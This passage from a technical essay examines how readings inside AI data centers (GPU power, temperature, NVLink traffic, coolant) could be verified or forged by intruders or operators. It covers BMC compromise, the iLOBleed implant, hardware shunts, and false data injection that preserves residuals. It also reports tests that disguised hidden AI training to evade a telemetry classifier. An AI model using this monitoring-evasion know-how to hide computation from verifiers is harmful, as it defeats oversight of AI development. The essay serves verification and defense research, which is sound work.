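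Iran's official account is that its staff did catch the virus. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organization, said that Iranian vigilance had stopped it before it could do harm. In *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) discuss this claim alongside an unusual stoppage a week earlier. On November 16, no cascade at the plant was receiving gas, and by November 22, 28 were running again. Iran gave no reason, but it may have been clearing out the malware or dealing with damage. A former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told Langner that in 2010 the team had done no testing of its own and was following Langner's published findings, which also fits poorly with Salehi's claim.

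## Who controls the instruments inside an AI data center?

The staff at Natanz had no second measurement of their rotor speeds, but the operator of an AI data center measures most things more than once. Cisco's *UCS C880A M8 Rack Server Getting Started Guide* (2026) shows 324 sensors on one server with eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 User Guide* (2025) describes a whole rack built as one machine, with 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, nine switch trays that pass data between the GPUs, and shelves of power supplies.

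The operator owns all this equipment, but its readings travel by several routes. A program that can falsify readings on one route may have no access to the others.

### The host and the management controller

Each server or compute tray contains at least two computers that can report on it. The host runs the operating system and the AI software. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer with its own processor and network port that works even when the host is off. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the BMC collects temperature, power draw and fan speed independently of the host's operating system. Administrators also use it to change a server's settings and to install firmware, the built-in software of a hardware component.

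The GPUs often have their own management controller. NVIDIA sells other server makers a ready-made GPU board called HGX, which includes one. In Cisco's server, this controller's readings are available at the network address of Cisco's BMC, so they pass through both controllers before leaving the server.

Monitoring software communicates with a BMC through one of two standards. The older, IPMI, defines commands for reading sensors and switching the power on or off. Its newer replacement, Redfish, uses web requests, so a program can fetch a temperature much as a browser fetches a page. Both standards carry commands as well as readings. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes software that uses Redfish to limit a GPU's power and to collect its power readings. Someone with an administrator's account on Cisco's BMC can read the sensors, shut down the server, and replace the firmware of the GPUs and of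 the BMC itself.

The same account can send test alerts with invented contents. One of Cisco's examples is an alert that the surrounding air has reached a critical 41 degrees. The sensor's reading doesn't change, but a monitoring program that relied only on alerts would receive a false one.

Separating the host from the BMC helps protect against intruders. Someone who breaks into the host can falsify what it reports, but the BMC continues to read its own sensors unless the intruder breaks into it too, as security researchers have done. The separation helps a verifier much less, because the operator has the passwords to both computers and can make their reports match.

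Signed firmware partly limits what the operator can do. NVIDIA's *Switch BMC User Manual* describes a security chip that checks new firmware before a switch tray uses it. If a component accepts only code that the manufacturer has signed, the operator can choose between official versions but can't install its own unless it finds a flaw or the manufacturer helps. The operator has more control with OpenBMC, an open-source firmware for management controllers, because it can rewrite the sensor code and compile the result, provided the board will run it.

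### Power

A GB200 rack draws electricity from a circuit in a nearby power panel. Its power shelves convert the alternating current to about 50 volts of direct current, which a metal bar carries to the trays. The equipment measures power at each stage.

Inside the tray, circuits near the GPU measure its current and voltage, and a small processor in the GPU converts these into a power reading. The reading can leave by two routes. The host's driver, the program the operating system uses to work with the GPU, can fetch it and pass it to the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which monitoring programs query. The management controllers can also fetch it and send it out over Redfish. The *NVIDIA Mission Control Manual* (NVIDIA, 2025), a guide to the software that manages such racks, lists the readings from both routes as available.

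A host that falsified the driver's reading would leave the Redfish reading unchanged, so comparing the two could expose the falsification. The comparison would not help if the GPU's own processor reported a false reading, because both readings come from that processor.

The power shelves offer a more independent check. Each contains six power supplies that measure the electricity going in and coming out, and a controller that collects their readings. This controller has its own login, and its data do not pass through the compute trays. Outside the rack, a circuit meter in the power panel can report to the building management system, the software that runs the site's power and cooling.

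Comparing these readings requires knowing how much power the rack's other parts normally use. In an example from the Mission Control manual, an idle rack's eight power shelves were drawing 28.8 kilowatts, while its 72 GPUs reported a total of 11.6 and its CPUs 1.6. The remaining 15.6 kilowatts presumably went to switches, network cards, memory, fans and losses in the power supplies. Without knowing the normal figure for these, a verifier could not tell whether the GPUs were underreporting by a kilowatt or two. The problem should be smaller when the rack is busy, because it then uses about 120 kilowatts, most of it in the GPUs.

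### Temperature

A GPU's temperature reading follows the same two routes as its power reading. Other sensors, such as those for the air entering a server, usually report to the BMC.

Oxide, a US server maker, explains the reasons for such an arrangement in RFD 88, a public design document. Its servers are not GPU servers, but the same reasoning applies to GPU servers. Oxide connects the temperature sensors and fans to a service processor, its counterpart to a BMC, because the cooling has to work even when the host has crashed. Oxide also has a rule that only one processor reads each quantity, and everything else must get the value from that processor, "never directly". This prevents operators from seeing inconsistent values, which can occur, for example, when two programs read a sensor at slightly different moments.

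Avoiding inconsistent readings makes sense for the people who run the server. But a verifier would want to see the inconsistencies, because a disagreement between two readers may be the only sign that one of them is reporting false data. Engineers created this shared control point for good reasons, without intending to deceive anyone.

Liquid carries most of the heat out of a GB200 rack. It runs through metal plates on the GPUs and processors, and sensors in the cooling equipment measure its flow, pressure and temperature. The Mission Control manual shows a rack in which 70.9 liters a minute went in at 26.0 degrees Celsius and came out at 30.8. If the liquid was water, which takes about 4.18 kilojoules to warm one liter by one degree, the heat it removed was:

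(70.9 / 60) liters per second × 4.18 × 4.75 degrees ≈ 23 kilowatts

The coolant readings provide a second estimate of the rack's power, but only for the liquid-cooled parts, since fans cool the network cards and storage. Both the coolant readings and the power panel's reading arrive through the building management system.

### Network traffic

The GPUs in a rack exchange data over NVLink, fast links that run through the switch trays. The GPU counts the data at its end of a link, and the switch can count it at the other. The GPU's count can be read through the driver or over Redfish. The switch tray has its own operating system, and a program on it gathers data from all the switches in the rack. An operator hiding this traffic would therefore have to change the counts from two different machines, either separately or after both had been collected in one place.

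The switch tray also has a BMC, which reads the tray's temperature and checks for leaks. The BMC is only partly separate from the switch's operating system. An internal link connects the two, and NVIDIA lets customers who leave the BMC off the network use its functions through the operating system.

Data leaves the rack through network cards, which count it for the host's driver to read. Some of these cards, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, have their own BMC. NVIDIA's *BMC Sensor Data* lists its readings, which include each port's temperature and whether its connection works. These readings could support a claim that a port was unplugged, but they would not show how much data went through a working port. The card's count of that data could be checked against the separate count kept by the switch at the other end of the cable.

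The table lists the main monitoring channels. Its last column covers changes made to a reading after it is measured, without new firmware in the component that measured it. "Host" and "BMC" there mean the compute tray's host and BMC.

| Channel | What measures it | First processor to read it | Who can change that processor's firmware | Can the host or BMC alter the value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU power | Circuits near the GPU | Processor in the GPU | NVIDIA writes and signs it; the operator installs it | Both: the host through the driver, the BMC over Redfish |
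| GPU temperature | Sensors in the GPU | Processor in the GPU | As above | Both, in the same way |
| NVLink traffic, GPU end | Counters in the GPU | Processor in the GPU | As above | Both, in the same way |
| Air temperature in the tray | Sensors on the boards | A management controller | The operator installs it; the board may require a signature | BMC |
| Network-card traffic | Counters in the card | Processor in the card | The card's maker writes it; the operator installs it | Host |
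| NVLink traffic, switch end | Counters in the switch | Processor in the switch tray | NVIDIA writes it; the operator installs it | Neither |
| Power-shelf input and output | The power supplies | The shelf's controller | The shelf's maker writes it; the operator installs it | Neither |
| Power of the rack's circuit | Meter in the power panel | The meter's processor | The meter's maker or the operator, depending on the model | Neither |
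| Coolant flow and temperature | Sensors in the cooling equipment | The cooling controller | The cooling supplier or the operator, depending on the model | Neither |

If a hacked server can't falsify either set of readings, that is encouraging for an operator worried about hacking. But it doesn't stop the operator from cheating a verifier, because the operator also controls the other places where the readings could be falsified.

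### Where the routes meet

The most convenient place to fake readings is probably the cluster manager, the software that collects them from the whole installation. In NVIDIA's racks, this is Base Command Manager, which runs on a server called the head node. It gathers the GPU readings, logs in to the power shelves and the NVLink management service, and exchanges messages with the building management system. The head node therefore handles power, temperature and traffic readings, including all those marked "neither" in the table.

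It also stores the passwords it needs to log in to these other devices. According to NVIDIA's Mission Control manual, the password for its main database is by default the same as the operating system's root password, which gives complete control of the machine. Anyone with that password could change the collecting program or, in many cases, use the stored logins to change settings on the devices.

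A verifier could bypass the head node and query each device directly, but the NVIDIA user guide shows that one management network connects to the compute trays, switch trays, power shelves and management switches. Whoever controls this network need not control the readings if every device encrypts them and proves its identity with a certificate. However, the Mission Control manual's sample settings for the NVLink service have certificate checking turned off. With that setting, another machine on the network could pose as the service and send false readings. Turning the check on would stop an intruder from doing this, but not an operator that can issue certificates for its own devices.

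The building's meters and cooling controllers may be on a different network with different passwords. If so, an attacker who controls the head node can falsify the copies of their readings stored there, but not necessarily the originals. But staff at some sites may use the same accounts for everything, so a verifier would have to check each site.

The collected data also contain gaps, which could give the operator an innocent excuse for missing readings. In one sample from the Mission Control manual, nine running switches are listed with a temperature of 0 degrees and a power draw of 0 watts. The software is obviously displaying missing readings as zeros. Cisco advises administrators to treat missing or outdated readings as unknown, not as a sign that all is well. A verifier should do the same, but it would also need to know how often readings normally go missing.

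A verifier also cannot complete this map from public documents. According to the Mission Control manual, many of the readings have no description, so their names have to serve as a guide. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists the detailed specification for managing HGX boards and the catalog of GPU telemetry only by their document numbers on NVOnline, a portal for the company's partners. Until NVIDIA or the operator provides such documents, the verifier should not count two undocumented readings as independent.

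### What honest readings can reveal

Genuine readings can reveal a great deal about what a GPU is doing. The best evidence comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which examines whether a monitor can distinguish training an AI model from inference (using a finished model) and from work unrelated to AI. This distinction matters because an agreement might restrict large training runs but allow inference.

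One dataset contains nine NVML counters, recorded once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models. The runs included training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and video rendering. The counters measure how busy the GPU and its memory are, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the GPU's connection to the host. None of them reveals the model or its training data, which should make companies more willing to share them.

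A program then classified the recordings in 30-second windows. On runs it had not seen before, it was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether the GPU was training. Part of the reason is that training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass used in inference. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as only processing it, and much more energy.

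The program wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. If that rate held in a data center with 10,000 GPUs doing only inference, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any moment. The verifier could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier, using 20 families of disguise over five rounds. They slowed training down, mixed it with inference, or made it resemble mining. In the hardest round, the evader could study the previous version of the classifier. One method was to run a copy of that version alongside the training and switch to other work whenever the copy indicated likely training. After the researchers retrained the classifier on other disguises, it detected between 43% and 87% of the disguised training from the hardest round, depending on the type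 of disguise. The 43% was for a training method that adjusts only a small part of a model, mixed with a large amount of inference. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a particular disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

Training spread over several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better even for unfamiliar disguises. This helps a verifier because large training runs need many GPUs. But the experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the largest real runs use many thousands.

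All of these results assume that nobody has tampered with the counters. This is reasonable if the suspect is a customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company, because the company controls the host's operating system. But if the suspect is the data center's operator, the operator controls it. The operator could replace NVML with a program that plays back readings from an ordinary inference job, and the nine counters would agree with one another because they would all come from the same genuine recording. The classifier's 98.2% accuracy therefore applies only to true readings.

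Rahman and Tajdari write that without protected hardware, an adversary with enough control over the software "simply returns forged values". Their scheme would need a way to read the counters that the operator can't interfere with, signatures that also prevent old readings from being replayed, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. Reading the counters through the BMC would bypass the driver, but the operator could still interfere. It might also be slower. Cisco suggests initially polling its sensors every 30 to 60 seconds, which would give at most one reading in a window where the classifier had 30.

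Rahman and Tajdari checked one of the counters against an outside instrument. They plugged a desktop computer into a consumer smart plug and compared its power readings with those from NVML during 49 workloads. In ordinary work, each extra watt reported by the GPU came with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so the GPU's reports were accurate on average. Individual readings typically missed the fitted line by about 38 watts, which could hide a small falsification for a second or two. The plug also measured power used outside the GPU, which the GPU counters missed. This rose from 68–80 watts in ordinary AI and scientific work to 180–230 watts under several of the disguises, which made the computer's main processor work hard.

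## Can one management controller falsify several readings at once?

A BMC reads or passes on most of a server's power and temperature readings, so anyone who controls it could change them together. They couldn't use the BMC alone to change the network traffic counts or the readings from the rack's other equipment.

Researchers have taken over many BMCs in tests, and attackers have taken over others in practice. But by late 2026 there appeared to be no public report of anyone using a BMC to falsify sensor readings, or of anyone forging a data center's power, temperature and network data together. The idea that a compromised BMC could falsify its sensor readings is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, because someone who can replace the program that reports a number can also change the number.

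The table shows which readings each party could change after a genuine component has measured them.

| Reading | Intruder on the host | Intruder on the BMC | Operator with its own BMC firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU power and temperature, through the driver | Yes | Only after getting into the host | Yes, because it also runs the host |
| GPU power and temperature, over Redfish | Only after getting into the BMC | Yes | Yes |
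| Air temperature and fan speed | Only after getting into the BMC | Yes | Yes |
| Network-card traffic | Yes | Only after getting into the host | Yes, because it also runs the host |
| NVLink traffic, switch end | No | No | Not through the BMC, but it runs the switches |
| Power shelves, circuit meter and coolant | No | No | Not through the BMC, but it runs this equipment |

### An intruder on the host

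Criminals have falsified two of a host's readings at once. Trend Micro's *Skidmap Malware Uses Rootkit to Hide Mining Payload* describes malware from 2019 that secretly mined cryptocurrency on Linux computers. The malware made the processor's load always appear low and falsified the traffic statistics for certain addresses. An administrator comparing the two readings would have found that they agreed, because the same program had altered both.

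The Skidmap mining malware may be the nearest public example of faking several readings at once, but it faked only what the host reported. Mining makes a processor draw more power and run hotter, and Trend Micro describes nothing in the malware that would have altered a power meter or a BMC's temperature readings. Comparing the host's reports with either could have exposed the malware.

The comparison with the BMC works only if the host can't control the BMC, and often it can. *Lights Out*, by the security researcher HD Moore (August 2026), describes five connections between a server's host and its BMC, in which neither side has to prove its identity to the other. Three give the host some control over the BMC, and two give the BMC some control over the host. On some products, someone with full control of the host can gain administrator rights on the BMC without its password. The evidence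 comes from particular products by HPE, Dell, Supermicro and others, and not every server has all five connections.

Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, recalls in *A Historic First* its 2019 demonstration that an attacker could plant malicious BMC firmware on a rented cloud server, where it would remain after the next customer took over the machine. This matters most when the suspect is a customer. A cloud company might compare the host's power readings with the BMC's to catch a customer who falsifies the host's, but a customer who can reach the BMC could falsify both. Moore notes that companies renting out whole servers switch off one of the connections from host to BMC, and advises others to do the same. Closing every such connection would make the two sets of readings separate again.

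### An intruder on the BMC

Falsifying a BMC's readings would be easier in one respect than what Stuxnet did, because Stuxnet had to deceive the plant's own control program as well as the staff. Someone who only wants to hide a computation has no reason to let the server overheat, so the BMC can keep using the true temperature to control the fans and change only the numbers it sends to the monitoring software.

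An intruder who did want to cause damage could also do so from the BMC. *PMFault* (2023) describes attacks through a server's management interfaces on the regulators that set the processor's voltage. These attacks could make the processor miscalculate or permanently disable it. In principle, the same BMC could then report a normal voltage, although the attacks in *PMFault* did not try to hide the damage.

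Many BMCs can be reached from the internet. Moore scanned it for remote-management devices and received responses from 126,151 addresses, of which 83,659 were BMCs and 27,796 (22%) looked like decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Moore also examined firmware from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 flaws in the products of 31 of them, rating 23 of the flaws critical or high. AI models did much of this work, so other people can probably now find such flaws more easily too.

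Most of the 123 flaws help only someone who already has a password, but four combinations of flaws, in three vendors' software, gave an outsider administrator rights without one. When Moore included the new findings, the share of devices on the internet that anyone could easily take over without a password rose from 2% to 23%. The internet sample includes decoys, and without them the share would be about 29%. The share was also about 29% in a separate sample of 130,448 devices inside company networks. That sample is probably a better guide to data centers, since a careful operator keeps its BMCs off the internet, but neither sample consisted of AI data centers.

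Moore says getting from the BMC into the host is harder than taking over the BMC itself, but NVIDIA's security researchers did it in work presented in 2023. They studied BMC firmware from AMI, a company whose software many server makers use, and found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits for them. From the BMC, they took control of a host's operating system without any of its passwords. Secure Boot, which checks the software a host starts with, was off on that machine, but the team also showed that it could turn Secure Boot off from the BMC.

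An intruder who controlled both computers could falsify every reading the server reports about itself, including its network traffic. NVIDIA's team was also able to change the memory of the program that answers IPMI requests, including requests for sensor readings. The team does not report trying to change a reading.

Attackers have also used such flaws outside the laboratory. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed another flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware that let an outsider take full administrative control without a password. On June 25, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added it to its catalog of flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks. According to Eclypsium, it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. In its notice, CISA does not identify the attackers or say what they gained.

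Eclypsium's list of what an attacker could do with the flaw includes installing malware, destroying hardware and making servers restart endlessly, but not falsifying sensor readings. An intruder who wants a ransom or an outage has little use for a false temperature, though a cheating operator would want one, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence about how hard forgery would be.

### The upgrade that never happened

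One known implant made a BMC give false information about itself. In 2021 the Tehran security company Amnpardaz reported malware inside iLO, the BMC in HP's servers. The company had been finding the malware, which it named iLOBleed, in attacks on Iranian organizations since 2020. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* covers Amnpardaz's findings. iLOBleed let the intruder keep control of the server even after an administrator reinstalled the operating system. The intruder used this control to erase the disks at intervals, in case somebody restored them.

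A firmware upgrade might have removed the implant, but when an administrator tried one, iLOBleed blocked it, displayed the progress of a simulated upgrade and then showed the new version number. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* says this makes the implant hard to detect. An administrator who checked the version after upgrading would have seen the expected number, because the infected controller supplied it. An engineer at Natanz who read back an industrial controller's program through an infected laptop would have been misled in the same way.

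The attackers made a visible mistake. Hulshof confirms in *DIVD-2021-00039*, a Dutch case file on the implant, that HP had redesigned iLO's web pages and that the attackers had not copied the latest design. An infected controller could therefore show a new version number on an old-looking page. A careful attacker would correct this, so a verifier can't rely on such mistakes.

iLOBleed is the best evidence that attackers can make a BMC display false information to its administrators. The false information was a version number, but the BMC also reports sensor readings. To fake power readings believably for weeks, attackers would have to make them change with the server's workload, and iLOBleed doesn't show that they could.

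### From one server to a rack

A single BMC covers only one server or compute tray, and a GB200 rack has 18 compute trays. Suppose the trays together use 100 kilowatts, or about 5.6 each. If one BMC reports half of its tray's true power, the rack's reported total is 2.8 kilowatts too low, which a verifier might attribute to fans and losses. If all 18 BMCs do the same, the total is 50 kilowatts too low, and the gap is obvious when compared with the power shelves, which still report the true amount.

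An intruder who can take over one BMC can often take over many, because the trays run the same firmware. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* points out that GPU clouds may connect thousands of servers through shared management networks. So the power shelves may be a bigger limit on how much an intruder can hide than the number of BMCs is.

To falsify the power and cooling readings as well, the intruder would have to break into other equipment, which also seems possible. *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment*, published by the security company Claroty in June 2026, describes flaws in both kinds of equipment. An intruder could have shut servers down through a network card for Vertiv's uninterruptible power supplies, which keep servers running during an outage. An intruder could also have gained complete control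 of the Tracer SC+, a widely used cooling controller made by Trane. Both makers fixed the flaws before Claroty published them.

Amir Zaltzman, a Claroty researcher who presented the company's work, says it aimed to find out whether hackers could cause blackouts and make a data center overheat. Neither he nor Claroty describes false readings, but a controller that collects cooling data and runs an intruder's code is in much the same position as a hacked BMC. Some equipment that measures power in the rack also has flaws. *Lights Out BMC Research*, a summary by Moore's company, runZero, includes Raritan's power devices among the affected products.

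*On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (2022) describes how an attacker on a building's control network could feed false room temperatures to the heating and cooling system. In the paper's mathematical model, a false temperature that is too high makes the fans, pump and chiller work harder, so the building uses more electricity. A false temperature can therefore cause a real change in the power meter's reading, unless the forger keeps the false value from reaching the equipment that acts on it.

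### A false sensor on a simulated satellite

Moore describes how someone could send false readings from a component inside the server, as well as from the host or the BMC. Network cards, power supplies and GPUs can share a management bus, a set of wires the BMC uses to query each part for information about itself. A component needs no credentials on this bus beyond being connected to it. A malicious network card might therefore be able to send readings that appear to come from a power supply, although Moore doesn't demonstrate this.

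Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) demonstrated something similar in *Silent Subversion*, using NASA's simulator for small satellites. They added a component that was disguised as an ordinary part from an outside supplier but built to impersonate the star tracker, which works out the satellite's orientation from the positions of the stars.

The component did nothing suspicious during testing and became active only after the satellite had been running for a set time. When the ground station then switched on the star tracker, the component switched it off again and sent false orientation data in the tracker's place, once a second and in the correct format. It also sent status messages indicating that the real tracker was on. The ground software accepted all of this as genuine and saved it in the mission's archive. Its logs recorded commands from the ground but not those sent between onboard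 components, so they would not have helped a later investigation.

This worked because the satellite's software identified each message's source only by a label that any component could copy. The ground software checked each message's format but not its sender or whether its contents were true. If a server's management bus has the same weakness, false readings in the right format could pass a similar check.

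Vanlyssel and colleagues compare their malicious component to Stuxnet, but the component replaced data from only one sensor, in a simulator. Many small satellites have a single star tracker, so nothing on board would contradict its faked data. A GPU rack at least has power shelves, whose readings could contradict faked data from elsewhere in the rack. The attacker also needed detailed knowledge of the message formats, which would be an obstacle for many intruders but not for an operator or a server's manufacturer.

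### An operator with its own firmware

An operator can falsify readings without exploiting a flaw or disguising a component if its servers accept firmware that it has written. Such servers are becoming more common. Moore expects OpenBMC, the open-source firmware, to become the standard, and lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and H3C among the companies that use it, along with the largest cloud companies. An operator may have good reasons to modify the firmware, such as removing features it doesn't use, so a verifier that finds modified firmware has not necessarily found cheating.

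The operator could add code that reports less power whenever a hidden job is running, and install it on every server as a routine update. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this, but it is ordinary programming. The operator could use its control of the hosts and the cluster manager to make the other readings agree.

An operator may want to falsify such readings even without an agreement on AI. *Verifiable Sustainability in Data Centers* (2023), which covers proof of energy use and carbon emissions, lists malicious service providers among those who might tamper with the data. Tampering can make customers pay too much, for example. The paper also warns that flaws in the software that certifies these records could let an attacker change them, replay old ones or add fake ones.

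### Checking which code is running

Defenses against intruders are fairly well understood. Moore advises administrators to turn off IPMI where they can, close the host's connection to the BMC and put the BMC on its own network. But these measures don't restrain the operator, so a verifier needs evidence about the BMC's firmware that the operator can't fake.

The first defense is secure boot. When the BMC starts, a small program fixed in its hardware checks whether the manufacturer has signed the firmware and runs it only if so. The hardware that holds this program and the key for the check is called a root of trust because everything else depends on it.

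The second is attestation, in which the root of trust tells the verifier what is running:

1. As the BMC starts, the root of trust computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The verifier sends a random number.
3. The root of trust signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature, and then compares the hash with that of the approved firmware.

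The random number stops the operator from reusing an old answer. If the root of trust is separate from the firmware it measures, an implant such as iLOBleed can't alter the hash. The implant could still show a false version number on the web page, but the hash would not match that of the approved version.

Open firmware makes the comparison more useful because the verifier can read the source code to see how it handles sensor readings, then compile it and compute the hash independently. This requires a build process that always produces exactly the same file from the same source. Otherwise, the verifier would have to trust whoever compiled the firmware.

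Separate roots of trust for the BMC, the host and the GPU also help, because someone who extracts the key from one can't sign for the others. But if one company made all three, its secret keys could become a shared control point. Components could also sign their own readings before sending them to the BMC. Vanlyssel and colleagues suggest testing this on the satellite's internal messages, but warn that signing uses processing time and power. A server has much more of both to spare than a satellite does.

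All of this depends on the checks working, and they have failed repeatedly. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes a check in Supermicro's BMC firmware that should have rejected any update the company had not signed. After Supermicro fixed a flaw in the check, the security company Binarly bypassed both that fix and the next one. On one model, Binarly's own code ran even with the root of trust turned on. Supermicro released a third set of fixes in January 2026, a year after the first flaw became public.

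Ivanov concludes that the latest fixes work, except that on one of the two models Binarly tested, someone who already has full control of the BMC might still be able to bypass them. An outside attacker must first gain that control, but an operator may well have it from the start.

Even a perfect check at startup can't detect code introduced afterward. The hash describes the firmware as it was when the BMC started, and NVIDIA's researchers ran their own code on a BMC that was already running. Unless something measures the code again, the verifier would still receive the approved hash.

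The hash may also leave out settings that affect the readings. IPMI, for instance, stores the factors that convert a sensor's raw number into watts or degrees in a table separate from the program. If someone changes a factor from 1.0 to 0.8, a server that draws 5,000 watts reports 4,000, without any change to the code. Langner suspects that Stuxnet did something similar to the pressure controllers at Natanz. The verifier should require the attestation to cover this table as well.

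### A true program with a false signal

Attestation can at best prove what the BMC does with the signals it receives, not that the signals are true. *Trick or Heat?* (2019) showed that electromagnetic interference can make temperature sensors misread without tampering with the systems that rely on them or setting off their temperature alarms. The software in those systems was genuine and worked correctly, but it acted on false temperatures. *Environmental Rate Manipulation Attacks on Power Grid Security* (2025) reports that researchers have manipulated temperature sensors this way from up to 16 meters away.

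An operator has simpler methods because it has physical access to the sensors. It could place an air-temperature probe in a stream of cold air, or wire a busy server's BMC to a probe in an idle server. The approved firmware would then report the wrong temperature, and if it signed its readings, the signature would still be valid.

The sensors on a GPU board are harder to fool because they sit close to the chip they measure, but hobbyists who want more speed from consumer graphics cards have long known how to do it. The card calculates its current from the small voltage across a resistor. If a hobbyist solders an identical resistor in parallel, half the current takes the new path, the voltage halves, and the card reports half the power for that circuit. The manufacturer's signed firmware is unchanged. Doing this across an AI data center would mean altering thousands of expensive boards by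 hand, and an inspector could find the extra resistor on each one.

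## Why can forged readings pass physical consistency checks?

Nearly all the electricity a rack uses turns into heat. If an operator underreports a rack's power but doesn't change the cooling data, the cooling water appears to carry away more heat than the rack produces, and anyone who compares the two readings can see the mismatch. But an operator that controls both readings can also falsify the cooling data to match the reported power.

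Suppose a rack draws 100 kilowatts and water flowing at 1.5 kilograms per second carries all the heat away. At 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram and kelvin (K, the same size as a degree Celsius), the water warms by:

100 / (1.5 × 4.18) ≈ 15.9 K

Now the operator wants to hide a job that uses 40 of the 100 kilowatts. It reports 60 kilowatts of power, so it must also report a temperature rise of:

60 / (1.5 × 4.18) ≈ 9.6 K

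A verifier who calculates the heat from the reported flow and temperature rise gets 60 kilowatts, which matches the reported power. The operator could instead leave the temperature rise at 15.9 K and report a flow of 0.9 kilograms per second, and either forgery takes one line of arithmetic.

This is a false data injection, in which someone alters readings so that they stay consistent with one another and with a physical model. Most research on it concerns power grids, whose control centers routinely check hundreds of readings against each other, but the same mathematics applies to a rack.

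### How a control center finds a bad reading

A grid's control center needs to know the voltages at the grid's junctions, called buses, because these determine how power flows through the lines. It can't measure all of them directly, so it infers them from its meters. Engineers call this state estimation, and the simplest version uses a linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities (the state variables), and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table with m rows and n columns. Each entry gives the change in one reading when one unknown changes by one unit. There are usually far more readings than unknowns, and this overlap allows the center to check the readings.

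The rack has one unknown, its power, and two readings. One comes from the power meter and the other is the heat calculated from the water. Both readings should equal the power, so H is a column of two ones.

The center then looks for the values of the unknowns that fit the readings best. It minimizes the sum of the squared errors and gives more weight to more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W contains each meter's weight, 1/σ², where σ is the meter's typical error. For a single rack with equally accurate meters, the formula reduces to the average of the readings. The residual, z − Hx̂, is what remains of the readings after the fit. The center divides each meter's residual by its σ, squares the results and adds them up to get J.

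If the readings contain only ordinary random noise, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the center can set an alarm threshold that genuine readings exceed only, for example, 5% of the time.

Suppose both of the rack's readings have a typical error of 2 kilowatts. If someone lowers the power reading to 60 while the water reading stays at 100, the best estimate is 80 and the residuals are −20 and 20. J is then 200, far above the threshold of 3.84. If someone lowers both readings to 60, the residuals are zero and there is no alarm.

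### A forgery that leaves the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this trick works for any system that fits the linear model. The attacker first chooses c, the errors it wants to put into the estimate. It then adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is:

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

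The matrices in front of Hc cancel H and leave c, so the estimate shifts by exactly the amount the attacker chose. The new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The forged readings produce the same residual as the genuine ones, so they set off the alarm only if the genuine ones would have, however large c is. For the rack, c is −40, so the attacker subtracts 40 kilowatts from both readings.

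A stricter threshold doesn't help, because J has the same value with and without the attack. Engineers had already developed methods for finding several related errors at once, but these would also miss the attack because, as Liu, Ning and Reiter point out, they all used the same residual test to detect errors.

An attacker who controls only some of the meters needs a version of Hc that is zero for every meter it can't change. The residual test imposes m − n independent conditions on the changes, so an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters has more numbers to choose than conditions to meet, and can always find changes that pass. Usually m − n + 1 is most of the meters, but an attacker who can choose which meters to control needs far fewer. The table gives the results for five standard grid models.

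| Grid model | Unknowns (n) | Meters (m) | Any set of this size is enough | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 8 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| 14 buses | 13 | 54 | 42 | 4 |
| 30 buses | 29 | 112 | 84 | 4 |
| 118 buses | 117 | 490 | 374 | 4 |
| 300 buses | 299 | 1,122 | 824 | 4 |

Four meters are enough even in the largest grid because each unknown affects only nearby readings. For instance, a bus at the end of a single line affects only the meters on that line and at its two ends.

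An attacker who cannot choose which meters to compromise needs many more. In the 300-bus grid, controlling a random 30% of the meters was enough about 60% of the time, and 40% was almost always enough. In the 118-bus grid, a random 30% was enough only about 10% of the time.

These attacks could put some error into the estimate, but not necessarily the one the attacker wanted. To put a chosen error into one chosen variable without changing the others, the attacker needed to control at most 10 meters in most cases. For ten variables in the 300-bus grid, the attacker needed between 55 and 140 meters.

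Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge that the attack is hard to carry out. The attacker has to know H, which power companies usually keep secret, and has to alter the meters or their data. Both requirements would be serious obstacles for an intruder, but a data center's operator already has the wiring plans, the cooling specifications and the meters. To hide a job in one rack, the operator would have to change that rack's readings and any totals that include them.

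### One true meter among forged ones

Suppose the verifier now puts its own meter on the rack's supply, as accurate as the others. It reads 100 kilowatts, and the operator can't change that reading. The three readings are 60, 60 and 100, so the best estimate is their average, 73.3 kilowatts, and the residuals are −13.3, −13.3 and 26.7. J is about 267, which is above the threshold of 5.99 for three readings and one unknown, so the alarm goes off.

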